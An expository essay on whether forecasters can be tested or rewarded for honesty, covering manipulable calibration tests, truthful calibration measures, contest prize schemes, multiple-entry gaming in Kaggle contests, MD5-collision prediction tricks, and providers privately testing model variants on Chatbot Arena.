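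Keeping the test secret does not help much. Foster and Vohra note that the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random draw from the tests it might be. If each of those tests passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, so does the random draw.

In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) describe how this affects someone who hires an expert. Suppose the contract pays $100 and imposes a $1,000 fine if the expert fails the test. An informed expert fails 5% of the time, so expects to gain $50. An ignorant expert who games the test can also expect at least $50, whatever the weather. Both accept the contract, so the buyer can't tell them apart.

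### Tests that see more or wait longer

Sandroni's theorem assumes daily forecasts and a deadline. Later work, including Shmaya's *Many inspections are manipulable* (2008), relaxed both assumptions. In the table, a "complete theory" specifies in advance the probability of rain after every possible history, including those that never occur.

| What the expert provides | When the tester decides | Can an ignorant expert pass? | Proved by |
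|---|---|---|---|
| Daily forecasts | By a fixed date | Yes | Sandroni |
| Daily forecasts | May fail her on any day, but never has to pass her | Yes | Olszewski and Sandroni |
| Daily forecasts | After infinitely many days | Yes, for all "Borel" tests | Shmaya |
| A complete theory | By a fixed date | Yes | Olszewski and Sandroni |
| A complete theory | May fail her on any day, but never has to pass her | Not on every test | Olszewski and Sandroni |

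The Borel tests include every test a statistician would normally write down. Shmaya found a test outside this class that an ignorant expert can't pass, but it relies on the axiom of choice and on infinitely many days of data. He found another by asking about events that no finite record can settle, such as rain on infinitely many days.

A tester who sees the expert's complete theory can also use what the expert would have forecast if the weather had turned out differently. Dekel and Feinberg used this in 2006 to build a test that an ignorant expert can't pass. Their proof needed the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni built such a test without that assumption. For each theory, their test uses small clusters of weather sequences that are together very unlikely under that theory, and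 the expert fails if the actual sequence falls in one of them. A truthful expert is therefore almost certain to pass. But the clusters lie so densely among all the possible sequences that no way of randomizing among theories lets an ignorant expert avoid them all.

This guarantees only that some weather exists on which the ignorant expert would fail. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that she is likely to meet it, or that a theory which passes is close to the truth. If she can list finitely many ways the weather might arise, she can choose a theory that is very unlikely to fail under any of them. Foster and Vohra add that she can take an extremely long time to fail.

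The tester could also restrict which theories she accepts. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) considers theories in which the number of wet days matters but their order does not. With infinite data, this restriction allows a test that an ignorant expert cannot be sure of passing, but with finite data the expert can still pass. None of these results gives a usable test to someone who has only one expert and limited time.

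### Comparing two experts

Testing works better with two experts, provided that one of them knows the true probabilities. Al-Najjar and Weinstein proposed multiplying together the probabilities each expert gave to what happened, and picking the expert with the larger product. Suppose the informed expert says 80% on half the days and 20% on the others, while the ignorant one always says 50%. If the outcome the informed expert thought more likely happens on 24 days out of 30, her product is about 320 times as large as the ignorant expert's.

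The ignorant expert can't do much about this. If the true chance of rain is p and she reports q, the ratio of her product to the informed expert's changes by a factor of q/p if it rains and (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. The expected factor is

p·(q/p) + (1 − p)·(1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1,

whatever q she chooses. The ratio starts at 1 and stays there on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. She can avoid falling behind only by giving nearly the same forecasts as the informed expert. As *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) summarises the result, the test either identifies the informed expert or the two sets of forecasts are close, in which case the buyer loses little by choosing wrongly.

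Feinberg and Stewart proposed a different comparison, called cross-calibration. It sorts the days by both experts' forecasts and checks each expert's calibration within each group. In the example, it rains on about 80% of the days when the informed expert says 80% and the ignorant one says 50%, so the ignorant one fails. An informed expert passes in the long run whatever the other experts do.

The comparison proves much less if neither expert is informed. Olszewski and Sandroni showed in another paper that several ignorant experts, each working alone, can produce forecasts that pass a test meant to pick out one who knows the truth. Foster and Vohra also point out that an ignorant expert who knows her rival's method and how the tester will compare them faces a single known test, so the earlier theorems apply again.

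### Limits on computation, and proper scores

The minimax argument assumes that the ignorant forecaster can carry out any strategy, however complicated. Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that is quick to run but takes a lot of computing power to game. It treats the sequence of outcomes as a large number followed by a list of its factors. The forecaster fails if the list is correct and she had not given it a high probability. To pass on every sequence without knowing how the outcomes arise, she would have to factor large numbers, and no efficient general method is known for ordinary computers. The test offers little protection in practice, because weather outcomes do not encode factorisations and a forecaster can game an ordinary calibration test with only the tallies and a random draw.

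A proper score gives forecasters no incentive to repair a record, but it can't certify an expert either. An average Brier score of 0.75 is the best anyone can expect on fair coin tosses, but a forecaster who gets that score on weather that alternates between wet and dry has missed an obvious pattern. To set a pass mark, the tester would have to know how predictable the events are, which is part of what she wanted the expert to tell her. Foster and Vohra make the same point about the log score and conclude that proper scores are good for comparing forecasters but not for validating one.

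A forecaster can even score better than another without knowing more about the weather. Hart cites a method he developed with Foster that takes another forecaster's reports and corrects her systematic errors. It is guaranteed to beat her Brier score by roughly the calibration part of her penalty.

### Calibration measures that make honesty the best policy

The Brier score is enough if an organiser only wants honest reports, but it measures calibration poorly, because a perfectly honest forecaster of coin tosses has an average penalty of 0.25 however long she goes on. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) looked for a measure that tends to zero for calibrated forecasts, stays above zero for miscalibrated ones, and gives forecasters no reason to lie. They found that all the existing calibration measures they examined fell far short of the last requirement.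 Forecasters can gain by lying even in cases that aren't contrived. If the events are independent and none is nearly certain, a strategic forecaster can make her total error under a common smoothed measure grow far more slowly than an honest forecaster's, which grows with the square root of the number of days.

Their remedy is to average the smoothed error over all possible selections of days, as if the tester tossed a coin for each day to decide whether it counted. A forecaster who uses a dry day to repair her record after a wet one can no longer rely on both days counting. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a constant multiple of the lowest that any strategy can achieve. This doesn't rule out lies that reduce the penalty by a fixed proportion. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, found that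 under measures based on the decisions people make with forecasts, a forecaster may gain by hedging in advance against uncertainty as well as by compensating for past errors.

A calibration measure can make honest reporting exactly optimal if the forecaster has to give all her reports before seeing any outcome. She then can't make up for past errors, but under ordinary measures she can still gain by giving similar cases the same number. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, propose a measure that removes this gain. For each threshold between 0 and 1, it splits the forecasts into those below the threshold and the rest. In each group, it subtracts the number of events that happened from the sum of the forecasts and squares the difference. It then adds the two squares and divides by the square of the total number of forecasts. The score is the average of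 this result over all thresholds.

Here is how this "averaged two-bin error" compares with the ECE for two independent events whose true probabilities are 40% and 60%:

| Reports | Expected ECE | Expected two-bin error |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% (honest) | 0.48 | 0.120 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.24 | 0.120 |
| 30% and 70% | 0.46 | 0.122 |
| 0% and 100% | 0.40 | 0.200 |

Every lie in the table improves the ECE, but none improves the two-bin error. The proof uses the fact that the variances of independent events add up. If the reports are honest, the expected squared difference in a group is the sum of p(1 − p) over its members. The total is therefore the same however the forecasts are grouped, and any bias within a group can only increase it.

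In this example, forecasting 50% for every case does as well as forecasting honestly. If the cases are a random sample, it does slightly worse than honest forecasting. If each case is equally likely to have a true probability of 40% or 60%, the expected error for two cases is 0.125 when always forecasting 50% and 0.120 when forecasting honestly. Both errors shrink towards zero as the number of cases grows, so even this measure is a weak test of knowledge. The proof also fails for events that tend to happen together, such as one party's victories in neighbouring districts on the same night.

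In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove that when outcomes arrive one at a time, exact honesty is incompatible with the other two requirements, even for independent events. Suppose that rain is a fair coin toss on each of the first 20 days and certain on each of the next 20. There is about one chance in a million that the first 20 days are all dry. If that happens, an honest forecaster switches to 100% and has twenty forecasts of 50% on her record, none of them followed by rain. If she keeps saying 50% instead, her record looks perfect, because it rains on 20 of the 40 days. This example covers measures that ignore the order of the days, and the full proof extends the idea to all other measures.

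Because such histories are rare, an organiser can design a score under which honest forecasting is very nearly optimal. Gokul and colleagues start with a smoothed calibration error, ignore any error small enough to be due to chance, and add a small multiple of the average Brier penalty. An honest forecaster's expected penalty is then at most slightly above the lowest achievable, and the ratio of the two approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of days grows.

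## Awarding a prize to the best forecaster

Most forecasting contests reward only the forecasters with the highest scores. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues explain that one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and costs less to administer. Netflix, for example, offered $1,000,000 to the team that could best predict how its users would rate films. But a contestant who gets nothing for coming second wants to maximise her chance of winning, which often requires a different report from the one with the highest expected score. Honest reporting is then no longer her best strategy under the Brier score, though it would be if the organiser paid contestants directly according to their scores.

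### Exaggerating to stand out

Suppose two forecasters compete for a prize by predicting a single event. One believes the event has an 80% probability and knows that her rival will report 90%. If she reports 80%, she gets the better Brier score only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95%, she wins if the event happens, which raises her chance to 80%. Her expected Brier score falls from 0.84 to 0.8175 (higher is better), but the prize depends only on whether she beats her rival.

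A perfect forecaster can even have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes an event with a true chance of 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can win only by being more extreme than one of them. Reporting either 0% or 100% gives her a 50% chance of winning.

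Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed a contest of this kind in 2007, with two forecasters and one event. As Witkowski and colleagues describe it, each forecaster cares partly about her score and partly about beating the other, and the wish to win typically leads her to report a more extreme probability than she believes. Exaggerating lowers her average score but makes her scores vary more, which helps her if she needs an unusually high score to win.

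Some contestants do choose their forecasts to improve their chance of a prize. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had built one model of the games and another of what his competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five, all of which earned prizes.

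### Luck in a large field

Even if everyone reports honestly, the winner of a large contest may be a mediocre forecaster. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant's reports were randomly too high or too low by a fixed amount, which ranged from zero for the best contestant to 30 percentage points for the worst. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestant never won.

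Comparisons between two contestants were much more reliable. A contestant with an error of 10 points beat one with an error of 15 points in 78% of simulated contests. The larger field is less reliable because the best forecasters all give nearly the same reports and get nearly the same score, while the reports of less accurate forecasters scatter around theirs. A few of the less accurate forecasters will have erred towards the outcome on most questions, so they can outscore the best.

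Aldous gives a case in which every true probability is 50%. A perfect forecaster reports 50% each time and scores exactly 75 points over 100 questions. Someone who reports 40% or 60% at random averages 74 but beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. In a field of 300 forecasters with errors of up to 30 percentage points, the winning score would be about 77, and the winner could easily be the 100th or 200th best forecaster. The perfect forecaster therefore has to add errors to her reports to have a real chance of winning.

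The paradox weakens when even the best contestants make sizeable errors. If errors range from 15 to 45 points, the more accurate contestants are more likely to win, though their advantage is smaller than one might expect. Aldous also points out that his contestants err independently, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. Some evidence also suggests that tournament success reflects skill. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, called its top 2% "superforecasters", and they stayed accurate over hundreds of later questions.

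### How a strong forecaster protects a lead

Having many questions does not guarantee that contestants will be honest, as Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2025). They call the common assumption that it does folklore, and cite Aldous's remark that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'", although he was writing about expected scores and acknowledged that contestants who only want to win should misreport.

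Their counterexample is a forecaster who is far ahead of her rivals. Suppose 20 independent events each have a 20% chance of happening. She knows this, while her rivals report 50% for every event. When each contestant reports the same number for every event, the Brier score favours whoever's number is closest to the share of events that happen. An honest report of 20% therefore beats 50% if fewer than seven events happen, because the midpoint between the two reports is 35%. If she reports 35% instead, the midpoint rises to 42.5%, and she wins if no more than eight events happen.

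| Her report | She wins outright if this many events happen | Chance of winning | Expected Brier score per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 or fewer | 85.9% | 0.830 |
| 20% (honest) | 6 or fewer | 94.1% | 0.840 |
| 35% | 8 or fewer | 99.0% | 0.818 |
| 49% | 9 or fewer | 99.7% | 0.756 |

The chances for 10% and 20% assume that there is one rival and that a coin toss breaks any tie. As more rivals share the tie, the honest report's chance falls towards 91.3%.

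By reporting 35%, she wins whenever the honest report of 20% would have won. If at most 35% of the events happen, 35% is closer to that share than 50% is, so she wins. If more than 35% happen, 35% is closer than 20% is, so she still wins if the honest report would have. A report of 49% does even better against rivals at exactly 50%, but a single rival at 45% would almost certainly beat her. The midpoint, 35%, leaves some room for rivals who stray a little from 50%.

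Monroe and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. Each of m independent events has a true chance of either p or 1 − p, with p below 1/2, and both are equally likely. One forecaster knows the true chances, while the others know nothing and believe 50%. Write p* for the midpoint between p and 1/2, and suppose that everyone's reports are, on average over the events, within ε of their beliefs. (The average is a root mean square.) If m is at least 21 and

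0 < ε < 1/2 − √(p*(1 − p*)) − 2/√m,

the informed forecaster's nearly honest report never does better than moving every report to the midpoint, and for some outcomes it does worse. It follows that contestants can't all be nearly honest and all be making their best possible replies to one another.

For p = 20%, the condition on ε can be met only if the contest has more than 7,500 events, and then only by an ε below 0.023. The paper's illustration, with 32 events, doesn't meet it. The same effect appears in the count above with only 20 events, but there the rivals all report exactly 50%.

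The gain from hedging also shrinks quickly as the number of events grows. With 100 events instead of 20, the honest report wins about 99.98% of the time, so moving to 35% can add at most 0.02 percentage points. A forecaster so far ahead has almost no reason to prefer either report, but a 15-point distortion would matter to anyone who uses her forecasts. The theorem also doesn't establish what contestants will actually do. Monroe and colleagues solve the game completely only for one or two events.

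### When two rivals stay nearly honest

There is a better result for two contestants who are closely matched. Monroe and colleagues prove that a contestant's best report is close to her belief on every event if:

- she is unsure of her rival's reports and of the outcomes, so that the difference between their scores on each event varies smoothly and by more than some minimum amount;
- the difference between their total scores has a standard deviation of at least 4 points, whatever she reports;
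- she thinks the contest is close, with a chance of winning between roughly 20% and 80%, whatever she reports.

One event changes the score difference by at most one point, which is small compared with the uncertainty about all the other events. Over that range, her chance of winning rises almost in a straight line with her score on that event, which is the condition under which a proper score rewards honesty.

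The bound on her misreporting is inversely proportional to the square root of that standard deviation. Since the standard deviation grows no faster than the square root of the number of events, halving the bound takes at least 16 times as many events. More events also tend to separate the contestants. If one is slightly better at predicting the weather, she will be far ahead after enough days. Honesty is therefore most plausible in contests of moderate length between equally skilled forecasters.

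The proof doesn't extend easily to contests with more forecasters. If ten forecasters are equally good, each has to beat the best of the other nine, so each expects to need an unusually high score and has a reason to exaggerate. Monroe and colleagues expect this to be usual in practice, since one forecaster is rarely far ahead of everyone else.

### A lottery for each event

No contest that picks its winner without chance can make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative. Witkowski and colleagues prove this by counting. With m yes-or-no events, there are 2^m possible outcomes, so there are finitely many sets of outcomes in which a report could win. But a contestant has infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must win in exactly the same outcomes. If her belief matches one of these reports, she loses nothing by submitting another of them.

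They therefore use lotteries, in a scheme they call I-ELF:

1. Every contestant reports a probability for every event.
2. Once an event's outcome is known, the organiser calculates everyone's Brier score on it. With n contestants, each one's chance of winning the lottery for that event is (1/n) × (1 + her score − the average score of the others).
3. After all the reports are in, the organiser draws one winner for each event.
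4. The prize goes to the contestant who has won the most lotteries, with ties broken at random.

The chances for each event add up to 1, and none is below zero or above 2/n. With three contestants they might look like this:

| Report | Brier score if the event happens | Chance in the lottery if it happens | Chance in the lottery if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.96 | 46.8% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 36.3% | 36.3% |
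| 20% | 0.36 | 16.8% | 46.8% |

If the first contestant really believes 80%, she expects to win this lottery with probability 40.8%. Reporting 100% would lower this to 39.5%. Her chance of winning is her own Brier score divided by n, plus an amount she can't influence, so the report that maximises her expected score also maximises her chance.

Subtracting the rivals' scores matters because a simpler lottery, which divides each score by the total of all the scores, can reward dishonest reports. In that lottery, her report changes the total as well as her own score. Suppose she believes 50% and her only rival reports 100%. An honest report would give her a 71% chance of winning, and reporting 80% would raise this to 74%.

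To show that honesty also gives a forecaster her best chance of the overall prize, Witkowski and colleagues consider one event at a time. Raising her chance in that event's lottery lowers every rival's chance equally, so it can never hurt her overall. They scale the score to stay just below 1, so nobody's chance in a lottery is ever exactly zero. The other lotteries could therefore always leave the contest so close that this one decides it, which means that a better chance in it strictly helps her. As with the lottery payments for a single forecaster, her attitude to risk doesn't matter.

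The argument requires the forecaster to believe that the events are independent. Suppose instead that the events are a party's victories in different districts, and that if the party wins a particular district, the forecasting contest is twice as likely to be close enough for that district's lottery to decide it. She cares about the lottery only when it decides the contest, so she gives twice as much weight to the case where the party wins the district. If she believes the party has a 50% chance of winning there, her best report is 67%.

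For related events, Witkowski and colleagues offer a simpler scheme that picks one event at random and gives the prize to the winner of that event's lottery. Contestants do best by reporting truthfully however the events are related. But with n contestants, none can have more than a 2/n chance of winning, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 would win at most 2% of the time.

Neither scheme assumes fixed beliefs, meaning that a forecaster would keep her opinion after seeing her rivals' reports. She may think they know things she doesn't. Some older schemes do assume fixed beliefs, and Witkowski and colleagues work through one with four contestants in which a forecaster who believes the probability is 80% does best to report 84%. She expects her rivals to report higher probabilities when the event is going to happen, and in that scheme their higher reports increase the weight on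 her own score.

### How many events the organiser needs

A contest that rewards honest forecasts can still pick the wrong winner. Suppose each event has one lottery, and the prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries. A perfect forecaster competes against 99 others who are certain and wrong every time. She has a 2% chance of winning each lottery, and each of them has about a 1% chance. After 100 events she will have won two lotteries on average, but at least one of the 99 will probably have won four or more.

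Witkowski and colleagues proved that their scheme picks the most accurate forecaster almost every time if there are enough independent events, but the number in their proof grows with the square of the number of contestants. Frongillo and colleagues tightened the analysis so that it grows roughly in proportion to the number of contestants, and showed that no analysis could do much better. They also studied another way of choosing the winner, known in machine learning as multiplicative weights. It adds up each contestant's Brier scores and draws one overall winner, with probabilities proportional to

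exp(η × total score),

where η is a small positive number. A lead of one point multiplies a contestant's odds against a rival by exp(η). Because η is small, one event barely changes anyone's chances, and each chance is nearly a straight line in the score on that event. Honesty is then approximately optimal. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if a report differs from her belief by more than 4η, some other report gives her a better chance whatever her rivals do.

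This proof assumes fixed beliefs as well as independent events. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) notes that related events are less difficult to handle when forecasters see each outcome before making the next prediction, because they can take it into account.

The formulas in the two papers give the following numbers of events. Each is enough for at least a 95% chance that the winner's expected average Brier score is within 0.1 of the best contestant's.

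| How the organiser picks the winner | 10 contestants | 100 contestants | 1,000 contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if everyone is honest | 1,060 | 1,520 | 1,980 |
| Most event lotteries won | 29,600 | 444,000 | 5,640,000 |
| Multiplicative weights | 120,000 | 166,000 | 212,000 |

The numbers in the table are worst-case guarantees, and a typical contest might need far fewer events. But a gap of 0.1 is already wide, equal to the difference between a perfect forecaster and one whose reports are all wrong by about 32 percentage points. Narrowing the gap to 0.01 would multiply every number in the table by at least 100. For comparison, Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events.

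Multiplicative weights needs about a hundred times as many events as ranking honest contestants by score. The two numbers grow at the same rate, from which Frongillo and colleagues conclude that strategic behaviour does no harm. To get the guarantee in the table, the organiser has to set η to 0.0025, which keeps misreports within one percentage point. In a contest with 100 events, a forecaster who leads a rival by ten points would then be only 2.5% more likely to win than that rival. Raising η to 0.05 would make her 65% more likely to win, but would allow misreports of up to 20 percentage points. Monroe and colleagues suggest dropping the lowest scorers and using a higher η among the rest, though they haven't proved that this works.

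Event lotteries are the safer choice for independent events if the organiser mainly wants honest forecasts and doesn't mind a lucky winner. If the main aim is to identify a good forecaster, giving the prize to the highest score may still work, because a strong forecaster who hedges does so to improve her chance of winning. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that this takes only about as many events as it would with honest contestants.

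### Prizes and rankings on public platforms

To study these incentives on public forecasting sites, Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a small tournament under the scoring rule of one site, Metaculus, with five questions about quantities and 30 ordinary contestants. A perfect forecaster who reported honestly finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting her forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Distorting a single question helped much less once the tournament had about ten questions. The simulation doesn't measure how often real contestants distort their forecasts.

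They found a more serious problem with the scoring on Good Judgment Open, a public site that recruits superforecasters from its top 2%. The site averaged a forecaster's Brier scores over the days a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves as "no" after a year. The first two weeks make up the whole average if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% therefore does best to report 74% at the start. Basing each day's weight on the question's planned length, rather than on how long it actually stayed open, would fix this.

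Sempere and Lawsen point to a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, on which the site's early forecasts looked too high in this way. They doubt that this was deliberate. The company behind the site told them that it had reported the flaw during the original government-funded tournament, but that other participants had voted against correcting it. A lottery based on such a score would have the same flaw, because the proof that the lottery rewards honest forecasts requires a proper score.

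Contestants also compete for more than the prize. Sempere and Lawsen warn that if a high rank brings job offers or prestige, a forecaster still has a reason to exaggerate under a lottery, and she can publicise her good results and keep quiet about the rest. They suggest keeping the winners anonymous, though the organiser might then have to offer more money. Alternatively, the organiser could publish a ranking by the number of event lotteries won. Witkowski and colleagues show that this keeps honesty optimal for independent events. Monroe and colleagues recommend showing less on the leaderboard during the contest, since a contestant who knows she is far ahead or far behind has the clearest reason to misreport.

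## Counting several entries by one contestant

Many contests let a contestant submit several entries and count only the best one. On a single yes-or-no question, this makes every strictly proper rule improper. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% probability. One honest entry earns a Brier score of 0.75 whatever happens. If she may submit two, she can enter 0% and 100%, and one of them is certain to earn the maximum score of 1. She would submit the same pair if she thought the probability was 80% or 3%, so the organiser learns nothing about her belief from her entries.

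To prove this in general, let p be her belief and r any other report. Under a strictly proper rule, somebody who believes r expects a higher score from reporting r than from reporting p, so r must score higher than p in at least one of the two outcomes. Adding r to her honest entry can never lower her best score, and it raises her expected best score if she thinks both outcomes are possible.

The gain is smaller in a contest with many questions, where only a contestant's best-scoring entry counts. Suppose every question is a fair coin toss. A contestant with two entries gets the highest expected Brier total by reporting 50% on every question except one, where she reports 0% in one entry and 100% in the other. This adds 0.25 points to her total, whether the contest has ten questions or a hundred. Four entries can cover every combination of answers to two questions and add 0.5 points, and 1,024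 entries can cover ten questions.

### Averages, random draws and revisions

Honesty becomes optimal again if the organiser counts the average score of all a contestant's entries. Each entry is scored with a proper rule, so she does best by making every entry equal to her belief. Entering 0% and 100% on a coin toss now earns an average of 0.5, compared with 0.75 for entering 50% both times. More generally, placing two entries at equal distances d above and below her belief lowers her expected Brier score by d².

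Drawing one entry at random gives the same expected score as averaging the entries' scores, so the same proof applies. The draw must not depend on the outcome or the scores. Under either method, a second entry does not raise a contestant's expected score.

Averaging scores over several entries doesn't fix a rule that is improper for probabilities. In Kaggle's 2024 basketball contest, each contestant could submit up to 100,000 brackets, which are complete lists of predicted winners, and received their average score. If 70% of her brackets had a team winning its first game, she earned 70% of the points for that game if the team won and 30% if it lost. This is the linear score from the first section, so she maximized her expected score by putting the more likely winner in every bracket.

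A forecaster who revises her forecast as news arrives also gives several reports on one question. She still does best to report her current belief if the organiser scores the forecast that stands at noon each day and fixes each day's weight before the question opens. This is because she cannot change her earlier reports, and each day's noon forecast adds a fixed multiple of a proper score to her total.

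The weights on a forecaster's reports must not depend on how often she revises. Suppose every revision counts equally, and a forecaster who once said 50% now believes 99%. If she files 99% once, her expected average score is 0.870, but filing it nine times raises that to 0.966. The weights also must not depend on the outcome, as they did in Good Judgment Open's averages.

### Showing only the correct predictions

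In an old fraud, the contestant picks the best entry himself. A swindler writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a share will rise this week and half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 who received the correct tip, again predicting a rise to half of them and a fall to the rest. After ten rounds, one reader has received ten correct tips in a row and may be willing to pay for the eleventh.

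Someone who sent the same guesses to everyone would have a one in 1,024 chance of such a record, but the swindler is certain to convince one reader. He sends 2,046 letters in all, and exactly half are wrong. If each letter counted as a forecast of 0% or 100%, his average Brier score would be 0.5, which is worse than he would get by saying 50% every time.

A forecaster can publish a commitment before the event to guard against the suspicion that she chose her prediction afterwards. She writes the prediction in a document, runs the document through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. After the event she reveals the document, and anyone can check that it gives the same string.

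Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007), in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, showed how this can fail. They announced that a Sony PlayStation 3 had correctly predicted the winner, and published a hash computed with MD5, then a widely used function. On the same page, they explained that they had made twelve documents with that hash, each naming a different winner. They displayed ten, including ones for Barack Obama, John McCain, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey, and withheld the other two names as a puzzle.

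The method used a known weakness in MD5. Given any two documents, Stevens and colleagues could compute blocks of data that made the two hashes equal when added to the files, and they hid these blocks in an invisible image. They paired up the documents and then joined the pairs, which took eleven collisions for the twelve files. Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation and an ordinary PC. Every file contained only one candidate's name, so a reader of the winning document could not have told that eleven other files had the same hash.

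A sound commitment therefore needs a hash function for which nobody can find two documents with the same hash. In *PlayStation 3 predicts next US president*, a mailing-list discussion of the demonstration, a protocol designer recommends that the party receiving the commitment also choose part of the hashed input. An unpredictable string at the start of the document would help if it arrived too late for the forger to compute new collisions. A string at the end would not stop this attack, because two files that already collide still collide after the same text is added to both.

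The forecaster should also add a long random string of her own. Otherwise, anyone who could guess the wording of her document could hash a version for each candidate and find out which one she chose.

Even a perfect hash function doesn't stop a contestant from publishing twelve hashes under different names and later revealing only one document. To prevent this, an organiser can keep a dated register with one commitment per contestant on each question, and give zero to any commitment the contestant doesn't open by the deadline. Zero is the lowest possible Brier score, so she never gains by hiding a bad forecast. The register works only if the organiser knows who the contestants are.

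### Two entries in Kaggle's basketball contests

For years, Kaggle's basketball contest let each team submit two sets of probabilities and ranked it by the better one. The score was the average log penalty over the games played, 63 in the men's tournament. Reporting 50% on an evenly matched game gives a penalty of 0.693 whoever wins. Suppose a contestant instead gives one side 100% in her first entry and the other side 100% in her second. One entry then has no penalty for that game, which lowers its average by 0.011, and the other entry's ruined score doesn't affect her ranking.

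That is a large advantage near the top of the ranking. In 2014 the winning team's two entries scored 0.530 and 0.541, and the second would have placed fourth. The team combined the same two models with different weights in each entry rather than betting on both sides of games, and 78% of the entries' predictions were within ten percentage points of each other.

Andrew Landgraf, the 2017 winner who modelled his rivals' entries (see the last section), chose his two entries as a pair. In a Kaggle interview quoted in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he put his chance of a top-five finish at 25% with the optimised pair, compared with 15% if he had submitted his best estimate of each game's probability. Part of the gain came from having two entries and part from tailoring them to the field, but we can't tell from his figures how much each contributed.

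Other contestants used the second entry more openly as a gamble. A 2016 contestant, in *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition*, welcomed the two-entry rule because it let contestants use one entry to aim for accuracy and the other to try for the prize money. *Kaggle March Madness Predictions*, a handout with code for the 2022 contest, suggests that people who add guesses to both entries may want to make those guesses "mutually exclusive". Suppose a contestant has a 20% chance of a prize if her bet on the final is correct and no chance if it is wrong. If the teams are evenly matched, one entry gives her a 10% chance, but two entries that bet on opposite teams give her a 20% chance.

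One contestant in the 2019 women's contest planned two entries, a plain one and one that gave three teams a 100% chance of winning their first games. The chance of all three winning was only about 10%. After two of them had won, the contestant discovered that a coding error had made the two entries identical. *Double check your work (Kaggle Women’s NCAA tournament 2019)* (2019) reports that the contestant was 294th out of 505 at that point and would have been 15th with the intended entry.

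The rules seem to have become stricter, and the contest now uses the Brier score. According to *Kaggle Submission Guide*, an unofficial guide to the 2026 contest, contestants can upload up to five files a day but must select the one that counts before the tournaments start. Choosing one entry before the outcomes are known removes the gain from betting on both sides, though a contestant may still exaggerate her predictions in that entry to win a prize.

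### Testing many models and publishing one

Developers of AI systems can face the same temptation when a ranking allows private tests. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of language models. A visitor enters a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. Chatbot Arena then computes scores from the votes, adjusting for the strength of each opponent.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the organisers had let a few providers test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in a single month before releasing its Llama 4 models.

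Suppose that the 27 variants are equally good, and that each score equals the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. Each error has a 97.4% chance of being below 1.95 standard deviations, so the chance that all 27 are below that level is 0.974^27, or about one half. On average, the highest score is 2.0 standard deviations above the true quality.

The effect in points depends on how many votes each variant gets. The Arena uses a chess-style scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If there are no ties and the opponents are equally strong, with known ratings, the expected inflation is as follows:

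| Equal variants tested | Inflation in standard deviations | Points with 300 votes each | Points with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 17 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 31 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 40 | 13 |

In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, picking the best of ten variants raised the score by about 100 points. Luck alone would produce a gain that large only if each variant had about 30 votes, so with realistic numbers of votes, most of the gain must come from real differences between variants. A provider that picks a variant because it is better does not mislead anyone about its quality, but does have an advantage over rivals who could test only one.

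Private tests also supply data that a provider can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% in a controlled experiment, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This supports their concern that models can become better at the Arena without becoming better in general. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, concluding that such rankings measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users. Private testing alone doesn't support that conclusion, because choosing the luckiest variant would inflate a score on any test.

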